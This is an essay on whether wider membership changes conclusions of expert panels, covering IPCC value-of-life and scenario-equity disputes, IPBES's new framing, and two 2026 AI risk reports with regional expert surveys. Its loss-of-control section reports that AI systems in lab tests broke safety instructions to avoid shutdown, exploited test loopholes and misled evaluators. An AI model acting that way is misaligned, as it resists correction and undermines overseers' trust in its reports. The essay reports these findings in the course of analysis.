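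| Rich-country value for everyone | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $150 billion |

The same people die in every row, so no further research on heat or disease could settle which total is right.

The draft put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so a reader could easily conclude that cutting them was not worth it. Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* reported that the richer countries of the OECD, with a fifth of the world's people, appeared to suffer twice as much damage as everyone else combined.

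India complained first. Before the Berlin climate conference in spring 1995, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other ministers that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In July, at an IPCC meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to accept the summary and called for all lives to be valued equally, preferably at the higher figure. The Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, had campaigned hard among delegations from developing countries.

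Some of the objectors were from the North. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, reported that Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, called the figures "ludicrous". Michael Grubb, a British energy researcher, thought the damage estimate was far too precise and almost certainly too low. He believed the true cost could be anything from almost nothing to 25% of world output. One of the economists, Rajendra Pachauri, was from the South. He worked at the Tata Energy Research Institute in India and later chaired the IPCC.

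The economists replied that they were reviewing what others had published. Richard Tol, one of the lead authors, said that little of the literature addressed the critics' concerns. David Pearce of University College London called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness" and refused to revise the chapter. He accepted that one could legitimately give all lives a common value, but said that the IPCC had not asked for this and that using an average would barely change the overall result. In the hypothetical example, using an average raises the damage from deaths by about 60%, which changes the total only modestly if deaths are a small part of it. He also saw no scientific basis for applying the rich-country value everywhere, which is true, but there is no scientific basis for using income either.

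Accounts differ on whether the chapter changed. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, a much later blog post, says the authors had to redo the analysis. If they did, they kept its main features. Costanza (1997) reviewed the published volume and found that the chapter still gave damages of 1 to 2% of national product for developed countries. He criticised it for using studies that based the value of a life on income.

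The governments' summary, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, changed much more. It stated that economists had no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It gave total damage only as a few per cent of world output, with poorer countries losing a larger share of theirs. It also stated that analysts may treat efficiency separately from fairness for policy purposes only if institutions exist, or could exist, to redistribute the costs.

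The factual claims about deaths therefore changed little. Governments changed the summary's framing to present the valuation as disputed, and they refused to endorse the values behind it. Wider authorship had little to do with this, since the team already included an Indian economist. An all-Northern team might have produced the same chapter, and the same governments would have rejected it.

New research played a larger part in what followed. In 1997 Samuel Fankhauser, Tol and David Pearce, who had all worked on the disputed chapter, published a way to weight damages by income. If the statistical life of a person with income Y is valued at kY, and the world's average income is A, multiplying by A/Y gives kA, the same value for everyone. According to the IPCC (2007), the 2001 assessment recommended weights of this kind in order to treat all human beings as equal. Political pressure probably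 prompted this change of values, and some of the original economists helped to work it out. They arrived at the world average value, which was lower than the one the objecting governments had preferred.

According to the IPCC (2007), the 2001 assessment gave essentially the same range for global losses as earlier work, 1.5 to 3.5% of world output, because lower estimates of market damage offset higher estimates of other harm. This fits David Pearce's prediction but doesn't prove it, since researchers had changed several parts of the calculation at once.

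### Unequal growth in the climate scenarios

A newer dispute concerns the scenarios the IPCC uses to describe how the world could limit warming. Modelling teams produce them with computer models of the economy, energy and land, and the IPCC collects and compares the results.

Hickel and Slameršak (2022) found in *Existing climate mitigation scenarios perpetuate colonial inequalities* that the scenarios on average leave people in the Global North using 2.3 times as much energy per person as people in the Global South. They also objected that many scenarios rely on energy crops, often grown on land in the South, to remove carbon dioxide while rich countries keep their energy use high. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024) analysed more than 500 scenarios in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* and found that Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and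 other regions, which together have most of the world's people, still had below-average incomes in 2050. Some regions will always fall below an average, so the size of the gap matters more than its existence. Still, a poor country has good reason to ask why no team has modelled a future in which it catches up.

Most models calculate the cheapest way to cut emissions worldwide, and cuts are often cheapest in poor countries. Some models instead maximise the world's total welfare. Without adjustment, their solutions would transfer money from rich countries to poor ones, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. Modellers usually prevent this by giving rich countries' welfare more weight, which keeps the distribution of income close to what it is now.

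The modellers reply that a scenario shows where the world could cut emissions most cheaply, not who should pay. Rich countries could finance a solar farm in Kenya, for example. In *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments*, Shonali Pachauri and colleagues (2022), several of whom build such scenarios, calculated how much money would have to flow between regions under different ideas of fairness. Modellers can also point out that growth rates are mostly inputs, which teams take from a shared set of possible futures. Poor countries catch up faster in some of these futures than in others.

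The reply is correct about what the models calculate. But it depends on institutions to share the costs existing or being possible, a condition that governments wrote into the 1995 summary. Rich countries have repeatedly paid less climate finance than poor countries asked for. The reply also does little to answer the complaint about energy. If Germany pays for the Kenyan solar farm, Kenyans in the scenario still use as little energy as before.

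So far the IPCC has mainly changed its framing, and its temperature results have stayed the same. Its 2022 summary includes the caveat that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and states that the IPCC is neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios. Both critical papers appeared later, so they cannot have caused the caveat, although similar complaints were already circulating.

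Broader authorship alone is unlikely to fix this, because IPCC authors can only assess scenarios that modelling teams have produced. Several of the best-known teams are in Europe, and Crippa and Bayer note that one Austrian institute, IIASA, supplied six authors of the 2022 report. The missing scenarios, in which energy use converges, require new modelling. If they appear in the seventh assessment, the people who fund modelling teams in India, Brazil or South Africa may deserve more of the credit than the people who choose IPCC authors.

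### From ecosystem services to nature's contributions to people

IPBES changed its central concept. Earlier assessments called what people get from nature, such as food, clean water and flood protection, "ecosystem services". The term helped ecologists talk to finance ministries, but it also suggested that nature is a supplier and people are its customers.

Bolivia objected to this view while governments were negotiating the IPBES conceptual framework. The version they adopted in 2013 placed "Mother Earth" and "living well" next to the scientific terms and used the phrase "nature's benefits to people". By 2017, IPBES had replaced "benefits" with "contributions", partly because nature also harms people, for example through disease.

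Díaz, Pascual and colleagues (2018) explained the new concept in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*. They argued that work on ecosystem services had relied mainly on ecology and economics and had left out much of the social sciences, the humanities and Indigenous knowledge. They listed 18 general categories of contribution but also let assessors use a community's own terms, so an assessor could describe a forest as a carbon store or as an ancestor.

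Defenders of the older term thought the change was mostly in labels. Leon Braat, then editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied that researchers in the field had been studying culture and working with social scientists for years. He had an obvious interest in the name, but many of the 18 categories, such as pollination and water quality, do closely match older ecosystem services.

Comparing the main findings gives a rough test of whether the new frame changed them. In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study that used the older term, found that 15 of the 24 services it examined were in decline. In 2019 IPBES found the same for 14 of its 18 categories. The percentages aren't comparable because the categories and periods differ, but both assessments found that people were producing more food while nature's capacity to regulate air, water and pests was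 mostly getting worse.

Values and framing clearly changed, and the new concept left more room for topics such as identity and a sense of place. Pressure from Bolivia's government started much of this. Membership probably helped too, because Sandra Díaz, an Argentine ecologist, was one of many experts from outside Europe and North America who shaped the concept, and IPBES had deliberately brought in social scientists. Earlier research also contributed, since critics of ecosystem services had been publishing for years before Bolivia spoke up. Because all three causes worked in the same direction, nobody can say how much the experts would have changed without pressure from governments.

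## Whether broader AI panels reach different conclusions about risk

The AI bodies have a much shorter record than the climate and biodiversity panels, but two of them published assessments within five months of each other, which allows a closer comparison. A team based almost entirely in North America and Europe wrote the Safety Report of February 2026, and forty people of 37 nationalities wrote the UN Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report of July 2026. If wider membership changes what experts conclude about risk, the two reports should differ. *Governing AI for Humanity*, from September 2024, adds the earlier view of the Advisory Body, which was nearly as international as the UN panel.

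### The reports topic by topic

The page counts for the Safety Report run from the start of one section to the start of the next.

| Topic | Advisory Body, 2024 | Safety Report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A few paragraphs; "uncontrollable" systems might one day justify a stronger agency | 8 pages; safety tests "could" miss dangerous capabilities | About a page in all; reliable methods of control "are lacking" |
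| Biological misuse | Biological systems appear in a list of dangers to people's safety | 7 pages; developers' tests "could not rule out" real help to novices | A few sentences; AI lowers the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
| Cyber misuse | General call to keep powerful systems from criminals and terrorists | 7 pages; attackers "are using" AI tools | Two-page box; AI has found flaws that people missed for decades |
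| Jobs | AI is likely to assist more than displace workers | 5 pages | Most of a two-page section; research "does not allow a clear conclusion" |
| Concentration of power | Recurring theme; AI "concentrates power and wealth" | No section of its own | Two-page section; a risk to democratic accountability |
| Languages and culture | Missing data linked to biased systems | No section of its own | Parts of two sections, a map and a box; most languages "underserved" |
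| Children | One box; impact assessments "essential" | No section of its own | Parts of two sections; documented serious harm |
| Environment | Energy use named among the main risks | Outside the chosen scope | One paragraph and an evidence gap; impacts "growing significantly" |
| Open-weight models | Favours shared open models, while noting risks | 6 pages | One-page box and a table; useful but "difficult to control" |

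The Safety Report has about 130 pages of main text and the Preliminary Report about 36, so each page is a larger share of the UN document. Loss of control still takes up a larger share of the Safety Report. The UN panel gave far more room to human rights, information, culture and children, which together fill about nine pages. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk. The page counts give this complaint little support, although the panel put its warning about catastrophe in the executive summary, the part officials are most likely to read.

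### Agreement on loss of control

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. If mainly researchers in a few rich countries worried about this, a panel with members of 37 nationalities might have left it out or mentioned it only as one item in a list.

The UN panel warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It added that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

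The two groups also agree that safety testing is weak. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The UN panel describes the same behaviour and adds that models can mislead evaluators about what the models know or can do. Both groups describe the evidence dilemma that governments face.

Where the tone differs, the broader UN panel is often bolder than the smaller team of Bengio and colleagues, even though the panel's forty members, who come from different places, might be expected to agree only on cautious wording. Bengio and colleagues consider three plausible courses for AI up to 2030: progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Under the heading of "possible" trajectories, the UN panel describes a single sequence, from larger models and early agents to "self-organizing and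 self-improving agents". The panel may have described only one partly because it lacked room for alternatives.

The panel's wording on control also varies within its report. The panel writes in the executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the chapter on governance that they "remain underdeveloped". A minister could take the first phrase to mean that no working method exists, and the second to mean that existing methods need more investment. The panel has no standard confidence scale that would settle which it meant. Its seven examples of evidence gaps include biological misuse but not loss of control.

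In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was much less definite. Its members had met people who feared human extinction and others who expected boundless benefits, and wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They chose to focus on near-term risks. They thought the prospect of uncontrollable systems might one day justify an international agency with enforcement powers, but did not recommend creating one yet.

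The Advisory Body's 39 members came from 33 countries, so a narrow range of nationalities can't explain why it put less weight on loss of control than the UN panel did. Two years of new evidence probably explain much of the difference, and Bengio's role as co-chair may explain some of it. The Advisory Body was also designing institutions rather than assessing research.

The agreement in 2026 is some evidence that a panel with members of many nationalities can still be concerned about losing control of AI. It is not strong evidence that all 37 share the concern, because the panel did not publish its members' disagreements.

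### What the UN panel added and left out

The UN panel's clearest addition is a long account of AI's benefits. The panel reports, for example, that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the drop in test scores.

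These examples affect judgements about risk, because an official in a country with few doctors has to compare a faulty diagnostic tool with no diagnosis at all. The Safety Report mentions benefits in health care, science and education but concentrates on risks.

The UN panel also gives much more attention to languages, children and the erosion of shared facts. On children, it cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also discusses AI toys and the case of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot urged him to "come home" to it.

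The UN panel says much less than the Safety Report about what developers and governments can do to manage risk. The Safety Report has nearly 50 pages on risk management, including technical safeguards, monitoring and ways for society to withstand harm. The panel's section on governance is about three pages long, though it also discusses safeguards elsewhere. The panel covers biological weapons only briefly and does not discuss military AI.

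The broader panel omitted military AI because governments had forbidden it to cover the subject. This is a loss compared with 2024, when the Advisory Body urged governments to follow up calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons and to define clear limits on their use. The Advisory Body's survey suggests that experts in Africa and Latin America worry especially about AI in armed conflict.

Broader membership also did not prevent the UN panel from making the familiar mistake of generalising from a rich country, in this case about jobs. Its chapter on the economy reports that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to over 60% of jobs, gives the starting year as 1945 and does not name the country. Readers could easily take this for a global figure. The body of the report warns against this kind of generalisation.

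### Why membership is a weak explanation

The scope of each report can explain most of these differences, regardless of who sat on the panel. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. The Safety Report covers risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Given those scopes, the same forty people writing both reports would have included a chapter on farming only in the UN report.

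The two projects also deliberately divided the work, which is partly why the Safety Report left out environmental harm in 2026 after covering it in 2025. The omission is therefore not evidence that Bengio and colleagues overlooked the subject or thought it unimportant.

Timing also matters, most clearly for cyberattacks. The Safety Report came out in February, before Anthropic and other companies began using new AI models in April to look for weaknesses in widely used software. The UN panel wrote two pages about the results. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known weaknesses, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

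The agreements are no easier to interpret, because the two reports are not independent. Bengio led the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and three other panel members had roles in the Safety Report. The UN panel's report also cites the Safety Report seven times, across two entries for it in the reference list.

The seven citations support points about recent progress, safety testing, alignment, the evidence dilemma, weak governance and the misuse of open models. The panel's main paragraph on loss of control has no citations, so readers can't tell how independently its members reached that view. Because the two groups share a leader and some sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

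Membership is a more plausible explanation for the material on languages. Several members work on languages that the big AI companies serve badly, and the panel cites research by two of these members. But the Advisory Body had raised linguistic diversity two years earlier, so the UN might have expected any panel to cover it. The members probably influenced the detail more than the choice of topic. The same is probably true of the material on children, whom the Advisory Body had also covered. The panel's specialist on children's rights online, Sonia Livingstone, is British, so her contribution supports having a mix of disciplines more than a mix of countries.

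### A list of developing-country priorities

*Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) lists what the panel should examine for developing countries. It appeared on 16 April, eleven weeks before the Preliminary Report, so the report can also be checked against priorities set out beforehand. Danish works at the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, but wrote in a personal capacity.

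| Request in April | Treatment in July |
|---|---|
| How access to AI, especially frontier models, is changing | Covered |
| Skills and capacity-building | Covered |
| Effects in particular countries, not global averages | Partly: a warning about evidence from rich countries, with few local results |
| Who gains and who pays | Partly: the panel calls this the unresolved core question |
| Building and financing infrastructure | Partly: much on who owns computing power, little on how poorer countries could pay |
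| A map of governance forums and whose priorities they reflect | Partly: a list of forums, without the test of representation |
| The value that companies extract from the Global South's data | No estimate |
| How well existing schemes for sharing AI's benefits work | No assessment |
| Technology transfer and cooperation among developing countries | No discussion of either as such |

The panel responded fully to two of the nine requests, partially to four and not at all to three. Those three are among the most contentious, since each concerns what rich countries or their companies might owe to poorer ones. The panel may have avoided them for that reason, or may have found too little research to review in three months.

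The check can't show that Danish influenced the panel, because access and capacity-building were already prominent in the Advisory Body's report and the panel would probably have covered them anyway. Some requests also went beyond the panel's mandate. For example, Danish wanted the panel to advocate for resources so that developing countries could take part in governance talks, which is a policy recommendation.

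Danish's list omits languages and children, which are among the UN panel's most distinctive topics. One author's list cannot represent the views of more than a hundred governments, but the difference shows that a panel can add subjects important to people in the Global South without following the agenda their advocates have set out.

### Concentration without redistribution

The UN panel describes the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries more fully than the Safety Report does. McNeil credits the panel for this but objects that it recommends no reforms to redistribute control over computing power, data and talent. Instead, the panel discusses how more countries could attract investment and join the AI economy.

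McNeil argues that a country can gain more use of AI while foreign companies still control the parts it cannot replace. For example, a government might raise the country's computing capacity by persuading a local company to build a data centre, but the centre uses Nvidia chips, rents cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon, and runs OpenAI's models. A global fund for AI could have the same result if technology companies supplied much of its computing power and training.

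The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, and McNeil accepts that the UN has no power to pass binding measures that redistribute control. A scientific panel that told governments to break up companies would lose some of its claim to neutrality, and probably some of its members' support.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the UN panel does make some recommendations. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that "proactive investment is needed" in neglected languages, and that a global fund may help. So its mandate does not fully explain its silence on ownership.

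The 2024 report supports the same conclusion. The Advisory Body was free to recommend anything, so a ban on prescribing policy can't explain its choices. It too proposed a fund that would accept money and services from private companies. Its members wrote that it was unrealistic to promise access to computing power that even rich countries struggled to get. They aimed to set a minimum level of access rather than change who owned the largest systems.

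The panel could say more about control without telling governments what to do. Its report already has a table showing that closed models give outsiders no control but let developers do the most to prevent misuse, while open-weight models give outsiders some control but leave developers almost unable to prevent it. A similar table could compare private, public and shared ownership of computing centres by cost, security and the owner's power to cut off users.

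Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is much more favourable. It praises the panel for putting the Global South at the centre of governance, but calls for more attention to public computing power, independent testing, and the effects of AI on tax and social security. It also says the two Chinese members made the report more comprehensive. This is hard to assess because its example is the coverage of Chinese open models, which were so widely used by 2026 that any competent panel would have mentioned them.

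Experts disagree about whether the present concentration will last. In a survey of 350 experts by CFR, the US think tank where Oweke works, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, which would strengthen the case for redistribution. The other 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, which would strengthen the case for controls on misuse.

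### What experts in different regions worry about

Surveys avoid some of the problems of comparing reports, because everyone answers the same questions at the same time. The most useful survey for comparing regions is the Advisory Body's poll of May 2024, which the United Nations published as an annex to *Governing AI for Humanity*. Of its 348 respondents, 175 were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others group and 173 were from elsewhere. They rated, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months.

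| Average concern | Western and Others | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| Harm to workers | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.96 | 3.37 |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.87 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

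Concern about unintended autonomous actions, the item closest to loss of control, was higher outside the Western group, the opposite of what would be expected if the worry were peculiarly Western. But this concern ranked near the bottom everywhere, and an unintended action can be far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

Western and non-Western respondents also ranked the risks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). The top four for both groups were damage to information, military use, inequality in who controls AI, and malicious use by non-state groups.

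One can use these averages to estimate the effect of changing a panel's membership, assuming that each member holds the average view of respondents from the same part of the world. An all-Western panel would rate unintended autonomous actions at 2.95. A panel with the UN panel's mix of 15 Western members and 25 others would rate them at (15 × 2.95 + 25 × 3.28) ÷ 40 ≈ 3.16. The top four risks would stay the same, and unintended autonomous actions would move up one place from last.

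Concern differed more by gender than by region. Across the 14 harms, the average gap was 0.35 points between women and men and 0.16 between Western and non-Western respondents. Women were more concerned about every harm, and the gap was largest for human rights violations, at 0.63 points. On this evidence, replacing half of an all-male panel with women would change its average level of concern more than replacing half of an all-Western panel with non-Western members.

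These numbers warrant caution. The UN found respondents largely through its own networks, so they are not a random sample. If individual answers typically vary by about one point, a regional gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, and only three of the 14 gaps are clearly larger. The Latin American and Caribbean average is based on 30 people. Responses within the "non-Western" group also varied widely, with overall concern averaging 4.26 among African respondents but 3.79 among those from Asia-Pacific. The survey predates most of the recent evidence about AI agents.

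Evidence from China is thinner. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April, and 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm. This fits the lower concern in Asia-Pacific, but students at two elite universities are not AI experts, and someone can expect AI to be good overall and still fear a catastrophe.

More recent surveys are better guides to what experts think now than to how regions differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 international experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took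 further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they put all 24 above 5%.

The five risks that the experts expected to be most severe included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the centralisation of power and false information. The list therefore includes both the Safety Report's main subjects and the UN panel's additions. However, "catastrophic" was a broad term that could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, an amount that a single hurricane can cause.

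A much larger University College London survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems to have found less concern. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the survey suggests they are not. This is compatible with the MIT result, since a catastrophe need not threaten humanity's existence. The samples also differ, because MIT chose people who work on AI risk and governance, while the London team surveyed AI researchers more generally. Recruiting from one of these groups instead of the other could change a panel's view of catastrophic risk even if the mix of nationalities stayed the same.
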